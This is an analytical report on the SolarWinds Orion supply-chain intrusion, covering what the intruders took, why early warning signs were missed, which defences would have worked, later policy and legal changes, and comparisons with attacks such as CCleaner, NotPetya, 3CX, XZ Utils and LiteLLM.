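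The Justice Department is the best documented example of an intrusion that continued after agencies were told to disconnect Orion. CISA issued that order on 13 December. The department learned of the intrusion into its email on 24 December and later estimated that the intruders had access until about 27 December, two weeks after the order. Disconnecting Orion was therefore not enough to end the intrusion, although the department's statements do not explain how the intruders first got in, so their access may not have come through Orion.

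In the worst cases, CISA advised organizations to treat their whole system of accounts and passwords as compromised, and possibly to rebuild the network from the ground up. An organization where SUNBURST had only checked in could rebuild its Orion server, change the passwords stored there and resume normal operations. The intruders had focused on the identity part of the network, which Neuberger called "the hardest to clean up".

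The clean-up took months. Each of the nine agencies had to complete a set list of tasks and then undergo an independent review to check whether the intruders were gone. By mid-March 2021, most had finished the review and the rest were due to finish by the end of the month, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration’s Response* (2021).

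### What the intruders took

The Justice Department has published the most detail. In January 2021, it said that the intruders might have opened around 3 percent of its mailboxes and that it had found no sign that they had reached classified systems. It later listed 27 US Attorneys' offices, which prosecute federal crimes, where the intruders had got into at least one employee's email. In the four New York districts, they had reached the accounts of at least 80 percent of staff. Both statements may be right, because 3 percent of the department's mailboxes could include most of those in a few offices. The access began around 7 May 2020, and the department assumes that the intruders could read every message and attachment in the compromised accounts.

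Public accounts of the other agencies are less detailed. In *Hackers in SolarWinds breach stole data on US sanctions policy, intelligence probes*, Menn and Bing (2021) noted earlier reports that the intruders had read email at the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments. People involved in the investigation told the reporters that the intruders had taken information about counter-intelligence investigations, policy on sanctions against Russians, and the US response to COVID-19. One of these people considered the exposure of counter-intelligence cases against Russia the worst loss.

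These sources were anonymous, and the Justice Department and the White House did not comment. But some of the evidence was fairly direct. Investigators could see search terms the intruders had used on the stolen files, including "sanctions". Microsoft reached a similar conclusion about the intruders' aims from the kinds of customers and accounts they targeted.

The intruders stole source code from Microsoft and other technology companies. Technology companies also lost digital certificates, which computers use to recognize authorized software, and SolarWinds lost email. Neuberger pointed to the number of technology companies among the victims because their products "could be used to launch additional intrusions". An intruder with leverage through one vendor can use it to look for another vendor to exploit. In January 2021 CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, knew of no other vendor whose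 product the intruders had altered in this campaign.

Nobody has published a full account of the losses. Neuberger advised assuming that the intruders had probably obtained any file or email on a compromised network, but this was a prudent assumption rather than a finding. Neuberger also said investigators had not ruled out that the intruders had deleted or altered data. The White House did not estimate the cost of the damage. Companies had less reason to be open than agencies did. OPB's *Report says Russian hackers haven’t eased spying efforts* (2021) noted a year after the discovery that the law did not always require victims to disclose an intrusion, and Menn and Bing reported that the SEC had opened a broad inquiry because some listed companies were reluctant to explain their exposure. As a result, very few of the about 100 companies have been publicly named.

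### The federal courts

The longest-running account of harm concerns the US federal courts' electronic filing system, which holds sealed indictments and information about cooperating witnesses. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that in January 2021 the courts began to accept highly sensitive documents only on paper or on a device such as a thumb drive, and to store them on computers with no network connection.

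In August 2025 it emerged that hackers had breached the federal court filing system again. Bloomberg's *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) reported that the intruders had searched specifically for sealed records and kept their access for several years. Its sources said investigators had found evidence of a Russian state group. The New York Times' *Russia is suspected to be behind breach of federal court filing system* (2025) reported evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible. In September more than 20 federal courts ended electronic viewing of sealed documents, according to Bloomberg's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025).

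The evidence that this was damage from SolarWinds lasting five years is weak. Bloomberg's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* reported that it was unclear whether the two breaches were related, though a person familiar with the matter said the later one involved vulnerabilities related to the earlier attack. Leiserson (2025), in *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, thought a single continuing incident was most likely but said different groups might have broken in at different times.

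The later intruders used stolen logins and a flaw in an outdated court server, neither of which required a tampered Orion update. Leiserson attributes the courts' long exposure to officials' decision to keep the system running while they gradually built a replacement, rather than accept a long shutdown to remove the intruders. If that is right, the courts' experience shows how hard it can be to remove an intruder from a system that has to stay running. It is much weaker evidence of what the SVR gained from Orion.

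### How much of the leverage came from Orion

Wales objected to calling the operation "the SolarWinds campaign". In an interview with The Wall Street Journal in January 2021, he estimated that about 30 percent of the victims, public and private, had no direct connection to SolarWinds. Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) and Axios' *The long tail of the SolarWinds breach* (2021) repeated the figure from the same interview, so they do not independently confirm it.

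The estimate is plausible but rather vague. CISA did not publish the number of victims behind it, and SecurityWeek noted that the agency had not clarified whether the unconnected victims included organizations that had received the update but not used it. Some individual cases are clear. The security firm Malwarebytes, which the intruders targeted through Microsoft's cloud services, used no SolarWinds products. The same group broke into one think tank several times and used Orion only once. Wales also said that the intruders had compromised some victims before SolarWinds shipped the first tampered update.

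The White House counted about 109 victim agencies and companies. If 30 percent of them had no direct link to SolarWinds, that would be roughly 33 victims, leaving 76 with a direct link. The larger group is consistent with SolarWinds' estimate of fewer than 100 and with CISA's conclusion in April 2021 that the intruders had reached most victims through Orion. But CISA also described the remaining victims as a limited number, which fits less well with 33, so it may have lowered its 30 percent estimate by then.

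*Broken Trust*, by Herr, Loomis and colleagues for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, raises a different objection. It argues that the case was "also very much about the security of cloud computing". It says the intruders wanted email and calendars in every case that had become public, and Orion was one of several ways to get to them. The intruders were able to steal this data by repeatedly abusing Microsoft's systems for deciding who may sign in and what they may see.

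The main point is right, though "every case" is a little too strong given the stolen source code and certificates. That point changes what the count of victims can show. An intruder with only a foothold on an Orion server would have had a good view of the network and a collection of passwords. Reading a department's email for seven months also required control of its sign-in system, which the intruders had to gain separately inside each organization.

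The SVR forged tokens with a signing certificate stolen from each victim, and a certificate stolen from one organization was useless at the next. It did not control Microsoft, so this was not leverage through a trusted vendor. Microsoft's wide adoption still helped, because a technique that worked against one customer would work against many others with the same setup. The cloud resellers are closer to the Orion case, because a reseller may hold administrator rights over many customers' accounts, and anyone who breaks into the reseller can use those rights.

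Compromising Orion let the SVR choose from thousands of organizations, including security companies that would have been difficult to enter from outside. Password guessing, by contrast, gives an attacker access only to organizations where someone has a weak password. Without Orion, the officers would probably still have reached some of the same agencies, since they were patient and had other methods. Nobody can say how many, because the SVR also had Orion when it attacked the victims it reached by other routes.

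## Evidence from investigators and official inquiries: why it stayed hidden, and what would have stopped it

At least four organizations noticed signs of the tampered Orion updates before the public heard of them. Three investigated but stopped without realizing that the problem came from SolarWinds' own update. The fourth, FireEye, kept investigating until it found the backdoor.

### The four sightings

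The Justice Department noticed the first sign of the compromise in late May 2020, when a server running a trial version of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet. The department asked Mandiant, the incident-response firm that FireEye then owned, to investigate whether someone had hacked the server. It also brought in Microsoft, for reasons that remain unclear. Kim Zetter reported the episode in Wired in April 2023, relying on unnamed sources, and Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023) quotes the main passages.

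The investigators suspected that hackers had broken directly into the server, perhaps through a flaw in Orion. SolarWinds' engineers looked for such a flaw and found none. Contact between the two sides ended in July with the question unresolved, and in August the department bought Orion. The department later estimated that intruders were reading its email throughout this period.

IEEE Cipher's *Items from security-related news (E173), June 2023* (2023) and Techzine's *‘Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020’* both summarize Zetter's report, so they do not confirm it independently. Techzine suggested that the department had tried to hide the embarrassment, because it had given 24 December as the date it learned of the hack. A more innocent explanation is that the December date referred to the intrusion into the department's email, and that the people who examined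 the trial server in the spring had not understood what they were seeing.

The second sighting was at a US think tank, where the same intruders broke in three times. *volexity news* (2021), a summary of work by the security firm Volexity, dates the break-ins to late 2019, early 2020, and June and July 2020. In the second break-in, the intruders stole a user's password and the secret key that linked the think tank's email to Duo, a service that asks for a second proof of identity at login. With the key, they could generate that proof themselves.

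The intruders used Orion only for the third break-in. According to Volexity's *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020), the firm concluded at the time that they had likely entered through the Orion server, but it could not tell whether they had exploited an unknown flaw or done something else. The machines had restarted several times before Volexity arrived, which wiped the evidence in their memory. Volexity decided it did not know enough to report the breach to SolarWinds.

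Palo Alto Networks saw the most direct evidence of the three. On 29 September 2020 one of its Orion servers looked up the intruders' domain. Unit 42, the company's research team, believes the intruders probably marked the server for further work at that point. Six days later the server downloaded Cobalt Strike, an attack toolkit the intruders also used elsewhere. Security software on the server recognized the program's behaviour and blocked it. Staff isolated the server, concluded the company had lost no data, and notified SolarWinds, but they thought the attack was a one-off.

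FireEye's investigation began in November with a suspicious login. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, later told CBS's *60 Minutes* that an employee appeared to have registered a second phone for confirming logins, but knew nothing about it when a colleague called. On 8 December FireEye announced that intruders had stolen the tools it uses to test customers' defences. Its investigators had traced the intrusion back to an Orion server, which held the earliest trace they could find. They then took the Orion software apart and found SUNBURST. FireEye published the discovery on 13 December, more than six months after the Justice Department first noticed odd traffic from its own server.

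### Why the first three did not expose the vendor

The Justice Department's investigators and SolarWinds' engineers were looking for a mistake in Orion. Searching the source code could not have found SUNBURST, because it was never in the repository, and by July SUNSPOT was no longer in the build environment. To find SUNBURST, SolarWinds would have had to compare a file it had already shipped with the source code it believed it had compiled. Engineers had little reason to do that unless they already suspected their own build system, and the file's valid signature made tampering seem less likely.

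Volexity had suspicions, but its evidence was poor. Palo Alto Networks had good evidence, but its software had stopped the attack, and closing the case was a normal decision for a company that deals with many attempted intrusions. Someone had to compare the cases to see a pattern, and no organization was responsible for collecting unexplained incidents that involved the same product.

SolarWinds was best placed to do it, because both the Justice Department and Palo Alto Networks had contacted the company. Ramakrishna, who became chief executive after the discovery, told NPR in an investigation published by WHYY that nobody working on the Palo Alto Networks report had been able to identify a supply-chain attack, and that SolarWinds had closed the ticket. Two reports several months apart are not many for a product with tens of thousands of customers, and there is no public evidence that SolarWinds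 concealed what it knew. Still, a vendor told of a possible flaw in its product has a commercial reason to be satisfied when its engineers find nothing.

FireEye had more at stake because it was a victim and had lost valuable tools. It also employed people whose job was to take apart unfamiliar programs. Few customers could have done the same work, and fewer would have paid for it because of one odd connection. The discovery therefore depended partly on the intruders' choice to attack a security firm. The operation might have lasted considerably longer if they had left such firms alone.

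An alarm in late May or June would have helped far more than the one in December. At that point SolarWinds was still releasing tampered updates, and the intruders had just begun their hands-on work. Unit 42 found lookups of the intruders' domain in its DNS logs starting in April. The lookups peaked in July and then declined until November. If the first investigation had reached the right answer, many of the machines that contacted the intruders over the summer could have been offline by then.

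### What the federal sensors missed

EINSTEIN, a US government system for detecting intrusions into civilian agencies, did not detect SUNBURST. Senator Ron Wyden asked why, and CISA (2021) explained in a letter to him that EINSTEIN has three parts. One records which machines exchange traffic, another raises alerts, and the third blocks attacks. All three monitor the boundary between an agency's network and the internet.

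EINSTEIN mostly compares traffic with a list of known threats, such as addresses that attackers have used before. Nobody had yet reported the domain that SUNBURST contacted, so it was not on the list. CISA also wrote that EINSTEIN's alerting component, built for the technology of a decade earlier, no longer gave the agency the view it needed because so much traffic is now encrypted.

This weakness was already known in December 2018, when GAO reported that CISA was working on ways to find malicious traffic that the lists missed. By the time of the letter, CISA had a machine-learning tool for this purpose at two internet providers, but described the tool's ability to find verifiable malicious traffic as limited. CISA added in its defence that commercial products of the same kind had also failed to detect the intrusions.

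CISA told Wyden that it knew of no agency or company whose technology for spotting abnormal network behaviour would have detected or prevented the attack. Its letter does not mention the Justice Department's trial server, where staff had noticed abnormal traffic a year earlier. The two accounts are compatible if CISA meant technology that would have identified the attack for what it was. The Justice Department's experience suggests that noticing strange traffic was easier than finding its cause.

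EINSTEIN became useful once someone else had found the backdoor. After private companies supplied the intruders' addresses, CISA could search its traffic records for past contact with those addresses. Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, said in Federal News Network's *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack* that EINSTEIN picked out suspicious traffic from a handful of agencies, which led to more victims being identified.

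### Slow sharing and missing logs

GAO's review of the government's response is the fullest official account of what went wrong after the discovery. The FBI, CISA and ODNI ran the response through a joint group, with support from the National Security Agency (NSA). GAO found that sharing information among agencies was often slow and difficult. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) quotes passages from the report in which officials from two of the agencies blamed restrictions on what they could share. Work with private companies went better. When the government set up a similar group for attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in early 2021, it gave several companies a larger role.

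Those findings concern the months after December 2020, so they do not explain why the earlier sightings did not expose the compromise. GAO's findings on logs are relevant to both periods. Some agencies kept logs for 90 days, others for 180, and some kept none. Six agencies told GAO they could not produce and keep enough data on their machines' activity to determine what had happened on their networks.

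On 13 December, an agency that kept logs for 90 days could look back only to mid-September, and one that kept them for 180 days could look back only to mid-June. The intruders had entered the Justice Department's email about 220 days before FireEye's announcement. Many agencies would therefore have had no record of how the intruders got in or what they did first, even if nobody had deleted any logs early.

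The clean-up also took longer than the White House had predicted in March 2021. GAO reported that several agencies still had steps to complete in June, and that CISA was still helping some of them remove the intruders. It warned that the SVR might have kept access that nobody had found.

### Testing the defences against the facts

Six defences come up repeatedly in discussions of the case, and the evidence supports some of them much more than others.

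| Defence | Effect on SUNBURST | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the Orion server's outbound connections | Would have made the backdoor useless | Staff must work out which connections each server needs and keep the list current |
| Comparing independent builds | Would probably have exposed the backdoor before release | The vendor must run and protect a second build system |
| Watching how programs behave on the server | Stopped the next stage at Palo Alto Networks | Licences, and staff to deal with alerts and false alarms |
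| A list of software components | None | Little to produce, more to keep accurate and use |
| Checking signatures | None | Almost nothing, since computers do it automatically |
| Keeping logs longer | Would have shown more of the damage, and sooner | Storage, and sometimes more expensive licences |

**Blocking outbound connections** has the strongest evidence behind it because some customers had done it. CISA agreed with Wyden that a firewall blocking all of a server's connections to the internet would have neutralized the malware. CISA had seen networks where such a firewall blocked SUNBURST's attempts to connect, and the intruders got no further in any of them. NSA and the standards agency NIST had already published advice to block all traffic a machine does not need.

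With a partial block, the customer's DNS equipment might still have answered the Orion server, and the intruders could then have learned the organization's name from SUNBURST's first lookups. But they could not have given the backdoor detailed orders, because those came over a direct connection to a second server.

Orion is an easy case because it can run without the internet. SolarWinds' chief executive told Wyden's office that customers gained only limited functions by letting the software contact the company. Many other products depend on cloud services whose addresses change, and CISA warned that a complete block might not be practical for some agencies. CISA also considered it impractical to require particular firewall settings across the government, because agencies' needs differ so much. It had no figures on how many agencies had divided their internal networks into separate zones,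 a related precaution it had long recommended.

Security experts who spoke to SC Magazine objected that blocking connections alone would not have protected organizations. They were right about the wider campaign, since the SVR also guessed passwords and abused cloud services. If most customers had allowed Orion to contact only SolarWinds, the intruders might also have adapted by trying to send their commands through SolarWinds' own servers, though this would have been riskier because the company might have noticed.

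**Comparing independent builds** of the same source code, compiled on two separate systems, would have caught the tampering at the build stage. SUNSPOT altered the code only on the infected build server, so a clean second system would have produced an Orion file without the backdoor. The comparison could also have revealed the October 2019 test, more than five months before customers received SUNBURST.

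Comparing two builds is difficult because they often differ slightly even when neither has been tampered with, for instance because the compiler records the time. Vendors can remove these differences, but in a large, older product this can take a lot of engineering. SolarWinds might not have needed a perfect match, because a backdoor of almost 4,000 lines would have stood out even in a rough comparison of the functions in each file. The second build system also needs different administrators and passwords, or the intruders could infect both. SolarWinds adopted parallel builds after the attack. Customers could not have made the comparison themselves because they did not have Orion's source code.

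This defence checks only that the finished program matches the source code, so it would not help in other cases where an intruder or an employee had put a backdoor into the source itself.

**Watching behaviour on the server** has one documented success, at Palo Alto Networks. The software there detected and blocked the intruders' next step, although it had not recognized SUNBURST, which had been on the server for some time. This might not have worked for other customers, given SUNBURST's precautions against security products. It also protected only Palo Alto Networks, because nobody traced the blocked program back to the update.

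**A software bill of materials**, a list of the outside libraries and packages in a product, would not have revealed SUNBURST. The intruders put it into a file that SolarWinds had written, so an accurate list would have looked the same before and after. Though people often recommend these lists as a response to SolarWinds, they address a different problem. They help thousands of organizations check whether they have a widely used component when someone finds a flaw in it.

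Signature checks did not catch the tampered file because it carried a valid signature, as Krebs on Security (2020) pointed out the day after FireEye's announcement. They can still catch an update that someone alters after it leaves the vendor.

With **longer logs**, many agencies would have known what the intruders had read, though the logs would not have kept anyone out. A year of logs would have covered the whole period from the first tampered update to its discovery. Logs might also have helped earlier. A Justice Department investigator who found the strange domain in May could have asked other organizations to search their logs for it, but only those that had kept them could have done so.

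The two defences that would have worked best were limiting what Orion could do if it were compromised and checking the vendor's build system against something outside it. Neither needed advance knowledge of the attacker. Signature checks and component lists both relied on the build system being secure.

### Turning the off switch against the backdoor

According to CISA, defenders used SUNBURST's off switch to stop the remaining copies on 15 December 2020. Microsoft and other companies took control of the domain that every copy contacted first and made lookups under it return a Microsoft address. SUNBURST was programmed to stop when it received any address in the same range.

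The intruders had probably put Microsoft's addresses on the list as a precaution. Microsoft often takes over domains that attackers use, and a backdoor that kept contacting such a domain would reveal where it was installed. The precaution protected the intruders' secrecy but also gave defenders a command that would work on every copy of the backdoor.

The takeover was possible because thousands of copies depended on one domain. An attacker who gives each copy its own server avoids this weakness, but has to run thousands of servers. The SVR used separate servers only for the later stages, where it had far fewer victims.

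The episode suggests that the unused access would have lasted roughly a few days once the operation was public. CISA ordered agencies to disconnect Orion on the first day, and defenders controlled the domain by the third. If the intruders had then tried to activate every dormant copy, they would have reached only some of them, because SUNBURST waited hours between lookups. An attack launched without warning would have given them more time, since defenders would have begun responding only after the damage became visible. By December the intruders had also switched off most copies themselves, so they had less access to lose than the 18,000 downloads suggest.

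### Executive Order 14028 and supplier attestations

On 12 May 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*, which required agencies to improve their logs, share information about incidents and install software that monitors individual computers. GAO had found problems with information sharing and evidence, and thought the order could help if agencies carried it out properly. In August, a memorandum required agencies to keep most logs immediately searchable for twelve months, then in cheaper storage for another eighteen.

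The order also created a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the body that investigates plane crashes, whose first review was to cover the SolarWinds intrusions. The board instead examined a flaw in the Log4j software component and never published a SolarWinds report. The government dismissed its members in January 2025. The public record therefore comes from GAO, Congress, the companies involved and reporters, none of whom had both the task and the access to establish why the early sightings did not expose the compromise.

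The main change for suppliers was the attestation, a form in which a software company declares that it follows certain secure practices, including separating and protecting the systems on which it builds its software. The White House budget office required agencies to collect these declarations before using a company's software, and the standard form came into use across the government in 2024.

The Trump administration first withdrew a plan to write the requirement into the general rules for federal purchasing (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026). Then on 23 January 2026 the budget office cancelled the requirement. Vought's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) made the head of each agency responsible for judging the security of the products the agency uses. The form is now optional, and agencies may decide whether to ask for component lists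 (Morrison Foerster, *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

The budget office called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and complained that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). The SolarWinds case partly supports this complaint. In 2020 the company could have signed such a form sincerely, without knowing that SUNSPOT was on its build server, and agencies would have had one more reason to trust the update. But the form covered the right part of the process, and an executive who has to sign a declaration about build servers may decide to have someone check them. The government required the form for less than two years, which is too short to show which effect was larger.

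Suppliers now face less uniform demands than they did in 2024. Morrison Foerster expects this to create uncertainty for companies, because each agency may ask for something different. For a customer worried about another SUNBURST, the more serious loss may be that no government-wide rule now requires a vendor to declare that it protects its build system. The old rule required that declaration, though it did not require proof.

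### The suit against SolarWinds

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. The case tested whether laws protecting investors could put pressure on a vendor. In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those about a security statement on SolarWinds' website to proceed.

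The two sides announced a settlement in principle on 2 July 2025 but never completed it. On 20 November the SEC dropped what remained of the case, and it cannot bring the same claims again. SolarWinds and Brown accepted no conditions except giving up possible claims against the government, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as discretionary and not necessarily a reflection of the agency's position on other cases.

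No court therefore decided whether the security statement was false, and the SEC's account of the intruders' VPN connection in January 2019 remains an allegation. According to the Harvard forum's analysis, the dismissal is a sign that the SEC will bring a narrower range of cybersecurity cases. A vendor deciding how much to spend on protecting its build system now has somewhat less reason to fear an SEC lawsuit, though it could still lose customers.

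### Evidence that the changes worked

Audits since 2021 have found that preparation has improved but is incomplete. In March 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, concluded that CISA had become better at detecting major attacks and limiting the damage. During the SolarWinds response, CISA had lacked staff, secure space and backup communications. HSToday's report on the audit said that CISA had completed most of its tasks under the executive order but still had no long-term plan for hiring the people it needed.

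Agencies improved their logging more slowly than their incident response. GAO (2023) found that agencies had become better at detecting, analysing and handling incidents, but that some still did not meet the federal logging requirements. Missing logs had hampered the SolarWinds investigation three years earlier.

CISA had told Wyden that it was urgently moving its detection tools from the edge of agencies' networks to the computers inside them, with the help of $650 million from Congress. This made sense because a tool on the server had stopped the intruders at Palo Alto Networks, while EINSTEIN detected nothing. But the funding may be hard to sustain. Members heard at a U.S. House hearing in September 2023 that CISA pays for agencies' monitoring tools for two years, after which the agencies must fund them themselves.

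The move was still incomplete in May 2026. GAO had recommended that CISA connect all willing large agencies to its Persistent Access Capability, which lets CISA's analysts search for intruders on agencies' own computers. GAO still listed the recommendation as open because some agencies had yet to join.

These audits measured staffing, tools and completed tasks. They did not test whether agencies would now notice a backdoor in a signed update, or whether an agency with a puzzling server, as the Justice Department had, would find out that an outside organization such as a think tank had the same problem. A realistic exercise could test both by giving several agencies a harmless imitation of SUNBURST and recording how long they took to connect their findings.

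## Comparison with other deliberate attacks through vendors

Three years before the SolarWinds compromise became public, intruders altered CCleaner, a free program that clears unneeded files from personal computers, in a very similar way. They changed it on the build server of its maker, Piriform, and customers received it with a valid signature. The added code sent the intruders each computer's name and a list of its software, and they picked a few computers for a second stage. The security company Avast bought Piriform in July 2017, after the intruders had reached the build server. According to Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018), customers downloaded the altered program 2.27 million times, and 40 computers received the second stage.

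SolarWinds was therefore not a new kind of attack. It is harder to say whether it was typical, because attackers have gone through vendors to spy, to destroy and to steal money. In the table, "time hidden" is the time from the first tampered release until someone recognized the attack.

| Vendor or product | Channel | Reach | Active use | Time hidden | Purpose | How it was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
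| SolarWinds Orion (2020) | Signed update, altered on the build server | Up to 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 customers | Over 8 months | Espionage | FireEye investigated a breach of its own systems |
| CCleaner (2017) | Signed installer, altered on the build server | 2.27 million downloads | 40 computers | 4 weeks | Espionage | A security firm warned Avast |
| M.E.Doc, Ukrainian tax software (2017) | Updates | Much of Ukrainian business; no exact count | Every machine the NotPetya malware could infect | About 10 weeks as a backdoor, hours once destructive | Sabotage | The damage was obvious |
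| ASUS, computer maker (2018 to 2019) | Signed update tool | Possibly over a million computers | Unknown; about 600 computers on a target list | About 7 months | Probably espionage | Kaspersky was testing a new way to detect tampered software |
| Kaseya, remote management software (2021) | A flaw in servers that customers ran | Fewer than 60 direct customers and up to 1,500 businesses they served | Nearly all of them | Hours | Ransom | The attackers demanded payment |
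| 3CX, office telephone software (2023) | Signed desktop program | Unknown share of about 600,000 client companies | Fewer than 10 computers known | Weeks | Probably theft of cryptocurrency | Customers' security software raised alarms |
| XZ Utils, a component of most Linux systems (2024) | Release files from a co-maintainer | Mostly test versions of Linux | None known | 5 weeks | Unknown | An engineer looked into slow logins |
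| LiteLLM, a connector to AI models (2026) | Package published with stolen credentials | Over 119,000 downloads | Automatic theft wherever the malware ran | 1 hour 19 minutes | Theft of credentials | Machines crashed and users reported it |
| Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services (2026) | Package published with stolen credentials | No published count | Automatic theft wherever the malware ran | 1 hour 45 minutes | Theft of credentials | Trusted volunteers reported it |

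### How reliable the figures are

Downloads, computers and customers are different units, so the reach figures are only roughly comparable. LiteLLM's figure is probably the most inflated, because automated systems often download a package again each time they build a program. Its 119,000 downloads may represent far fewer organizations.

Sources also disagree about how long the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available and how many times they were downloaded. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), wrote in *Security Townhall Updates* that the versions were available for about 40 minutes. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported over 40,000 downloads. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library that distributed the package,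 gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to removal and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures deserve more weight because it ran the servers. They imply nearly 800 downloads a minute, or about 31,000 in 40 minutes, so InfoQ's lower count may be an early estimate that covered too short a period.

The CCleaner figure for active use changed twice. Avast at first believed that nobody had been harmed, because it saw no second stage on the computers of the roughly 30 percent of CCleaner users who also ran its security software, SecurityWeek reported. Investigators then found from the intruders' command server logs that 20 computers in eight organizations had received the second stage, according to SecurityWeek. The final count was 40 computers. Without the server's records, CCleaner would probably have been considered a failed attack. Other cases with no known active use, including XZ Utils,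 should be treated with the same caution.

Accounts of the Kaseya attack differ on a more basic point, whether the attackers altered the vendor's product. ENISA (2021), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, wrote a few weeks after the attack that Kaseya had distributed an update containing the attackers' code. Kaseya said it had found no sign that anyone had altered its product. It said the attackers exploited a flaw in servers that customers ran themselves, then used the product's normal functions to send ransomware to the computers those servers managed. I find Kaseya's version more convincing, since a tampered update should have reached far more than 60 of its tens of thousands of customers. If it is right, the attackers never controlled the vendor, and the case is better evidence of the power of management software than of leverage through a supplier.

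### Do spies reach widely and use narrowly?

CCleaner, ASUS and SolarWinds all fit this description. The CCleaner intruders exploited the access they gained from about one download in 57,000, compared with about one in 180 for SolarWinds.

A low ratio may reflect who uses a product more than how careful the intruders were, so it is not evidence that the CCleaner intruders were hundreds of times more restrained. Most people who downloaded CCleaner were of no interest to a foreign intelligence service. Herr and colleagues note that the companies the intruders went on to target were technology and telecommunications firms, mostly in East and Southeast Asia. Orion's customers were large organizations, many of which would have interested such a service. The share of worthwhile targets the intruders left alone would be a better measure of restraint, but nobody outside the intelligence services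 knows which targets the intruders considered worthwhile.

The ASUS intruders chose their targets earlier than the SVR did. They put a list of network-card addresses into the malware, which checked each computer against the list and did nothing visible on computers that weren't on it. Kaspersky extracted about 600 addresses from the samples it had. The intruders must have collected these addresses before the first update went out, and they could not add a victim later without releasing new malware. SUNBURST was more flexible because SVR officers could see who had installed it before choosing their targets. Kaspersky never obtained the second stage of the ASUS malware, so the number of computers the intruders went on to exploit is unknown.

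Able Desktop, a Mongolian messaging program, does not fit well the pattern of spies reaching many customers through a vendor and then exploiting only a few. More than 430 government agencies used software from the company that made it. Herr and colleagues describe how intruders entered the company through phishing and put malware on its update server. They did not need a signature, because the company never signed its updates. Nearly all the company's customers were government offices, so spies interested in Mongolia had little reason to search for a few good targets among them. Spies seem to be selective when most of a vendor's customers are irrelevant to them, but a vendor that serves one government may give them nearly everything they want at once. Public accounts do not establish how many of the agencies the intruders entered.

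The 3CX attack also complicates the pattern, because the attackers were selective but seem to have wanted money. The security firm Mandiant linked them to North Korea. Kaspersky found a more capable backdoor on fewer than ten computers and noted that the attackers were particularly interested in cryptocurrency companies. An attacker who plans to steal from a few rich victims has much the same reason as a spy to avoid detection. The useful distinction is probably between goals that depend on secrecy, most commonly espionage, and goals that don't.

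### Do saboteurs and criminals use everything at once?

Ransomware attackers have to tell victims about the attack to collect a ransom. The criminals who attacked Kaseya's customers encrypted files on the eve of a US holiday weekend, and Kaseya told customers to switch off their servers the same day.

The attackers behind NotPetya, usually the main example of indiscriminate use, could identify the organizations they had compromised. The security firm ESET found that at least three M.E.Doc updates, the first in April 2017, had contained a backdoor that collected the official registration number of each organization that installed it. The attackers therefore knew whose network they were on far more reliably than the SVR, which apparently mistook a window maker for Microsoft. They held this access for about ten weeks, then used it on 27 June to release malware that made data unrecoverable on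 every machine it could infect.

NotPetya is the closest known precedent for the disruption that the SVR could have caused but did not. Its attackers had quiet access to many organizations and, when they chose to, gave up secrecy to cause damage. It also helps show how long attackers would need to keep their access to cause such disruption. NotPetya did most of its damage within one day, less than the two days defenders needed to take over SUNBURST's domain.

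The Atlantic Council's *Deep impact* puts the damage at over $10 billion, with the shipping company Maersk, the delivery company FedEx and the drug maker Merck among the victims. The malware entered networks through M.E.Doc but then spread by itself, using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows, so part of the damage had little to do with the vendor. The attackers gave up control over whom they hit, and some of the victims were Russian companies. An adversary that wants to harm one country and spare its own would have reason to avoid this method.

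The LiteLLM attack was closer to what people usually expect of criminals. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers, then sent them to the attackers. It did not wait two weeks or check whose machine it was on. Slashdot's *Popular LiteLLM PyPI Package Backdoored To Steal Credentials, Auth Tokens* reported that the attackers claimed to have taken data from hundreds of thousands of devices. That figure exceeds the number of downloads.

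Even here, "everything at once" describes only the theft, because a thief with thousands of stolen credentials can sort them afterwards and use a few. Removing the package does not cancel the stolen credentials, so LiteLLM told anyone who had installed it to replace every password and key on the affected machine. The SVR sorted its victims before doing anything noticeable, whereas the LiteLLM attackers could still sort theirs after being discovered, until the victims changed their credentials.

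### Why some attacks are found within hours

The criminal attacks in the table lasted hours, while the confirmed espionage cases lasted weeks or months. The attackers' patience surely contributed to this difference, but criminals and spies also tended to choose different channels.

LiteLLM and Telnyx are open source, so anyone can read their code, whereas Orion's customers had only the finished program. Security researchers also regularly scan new packages on PyPI, and users can report a suspicious one with a button. The Atlantic Council's *Breaking trust* found that criminals were behind most attacks on open-source code and that people usually discovered these attacks quickly, while states were more likely to hijack updates. Because the type of attacker and the channel are so closely linked, a simple comparison cannot separate their effects on how quickly an attack is discovered.

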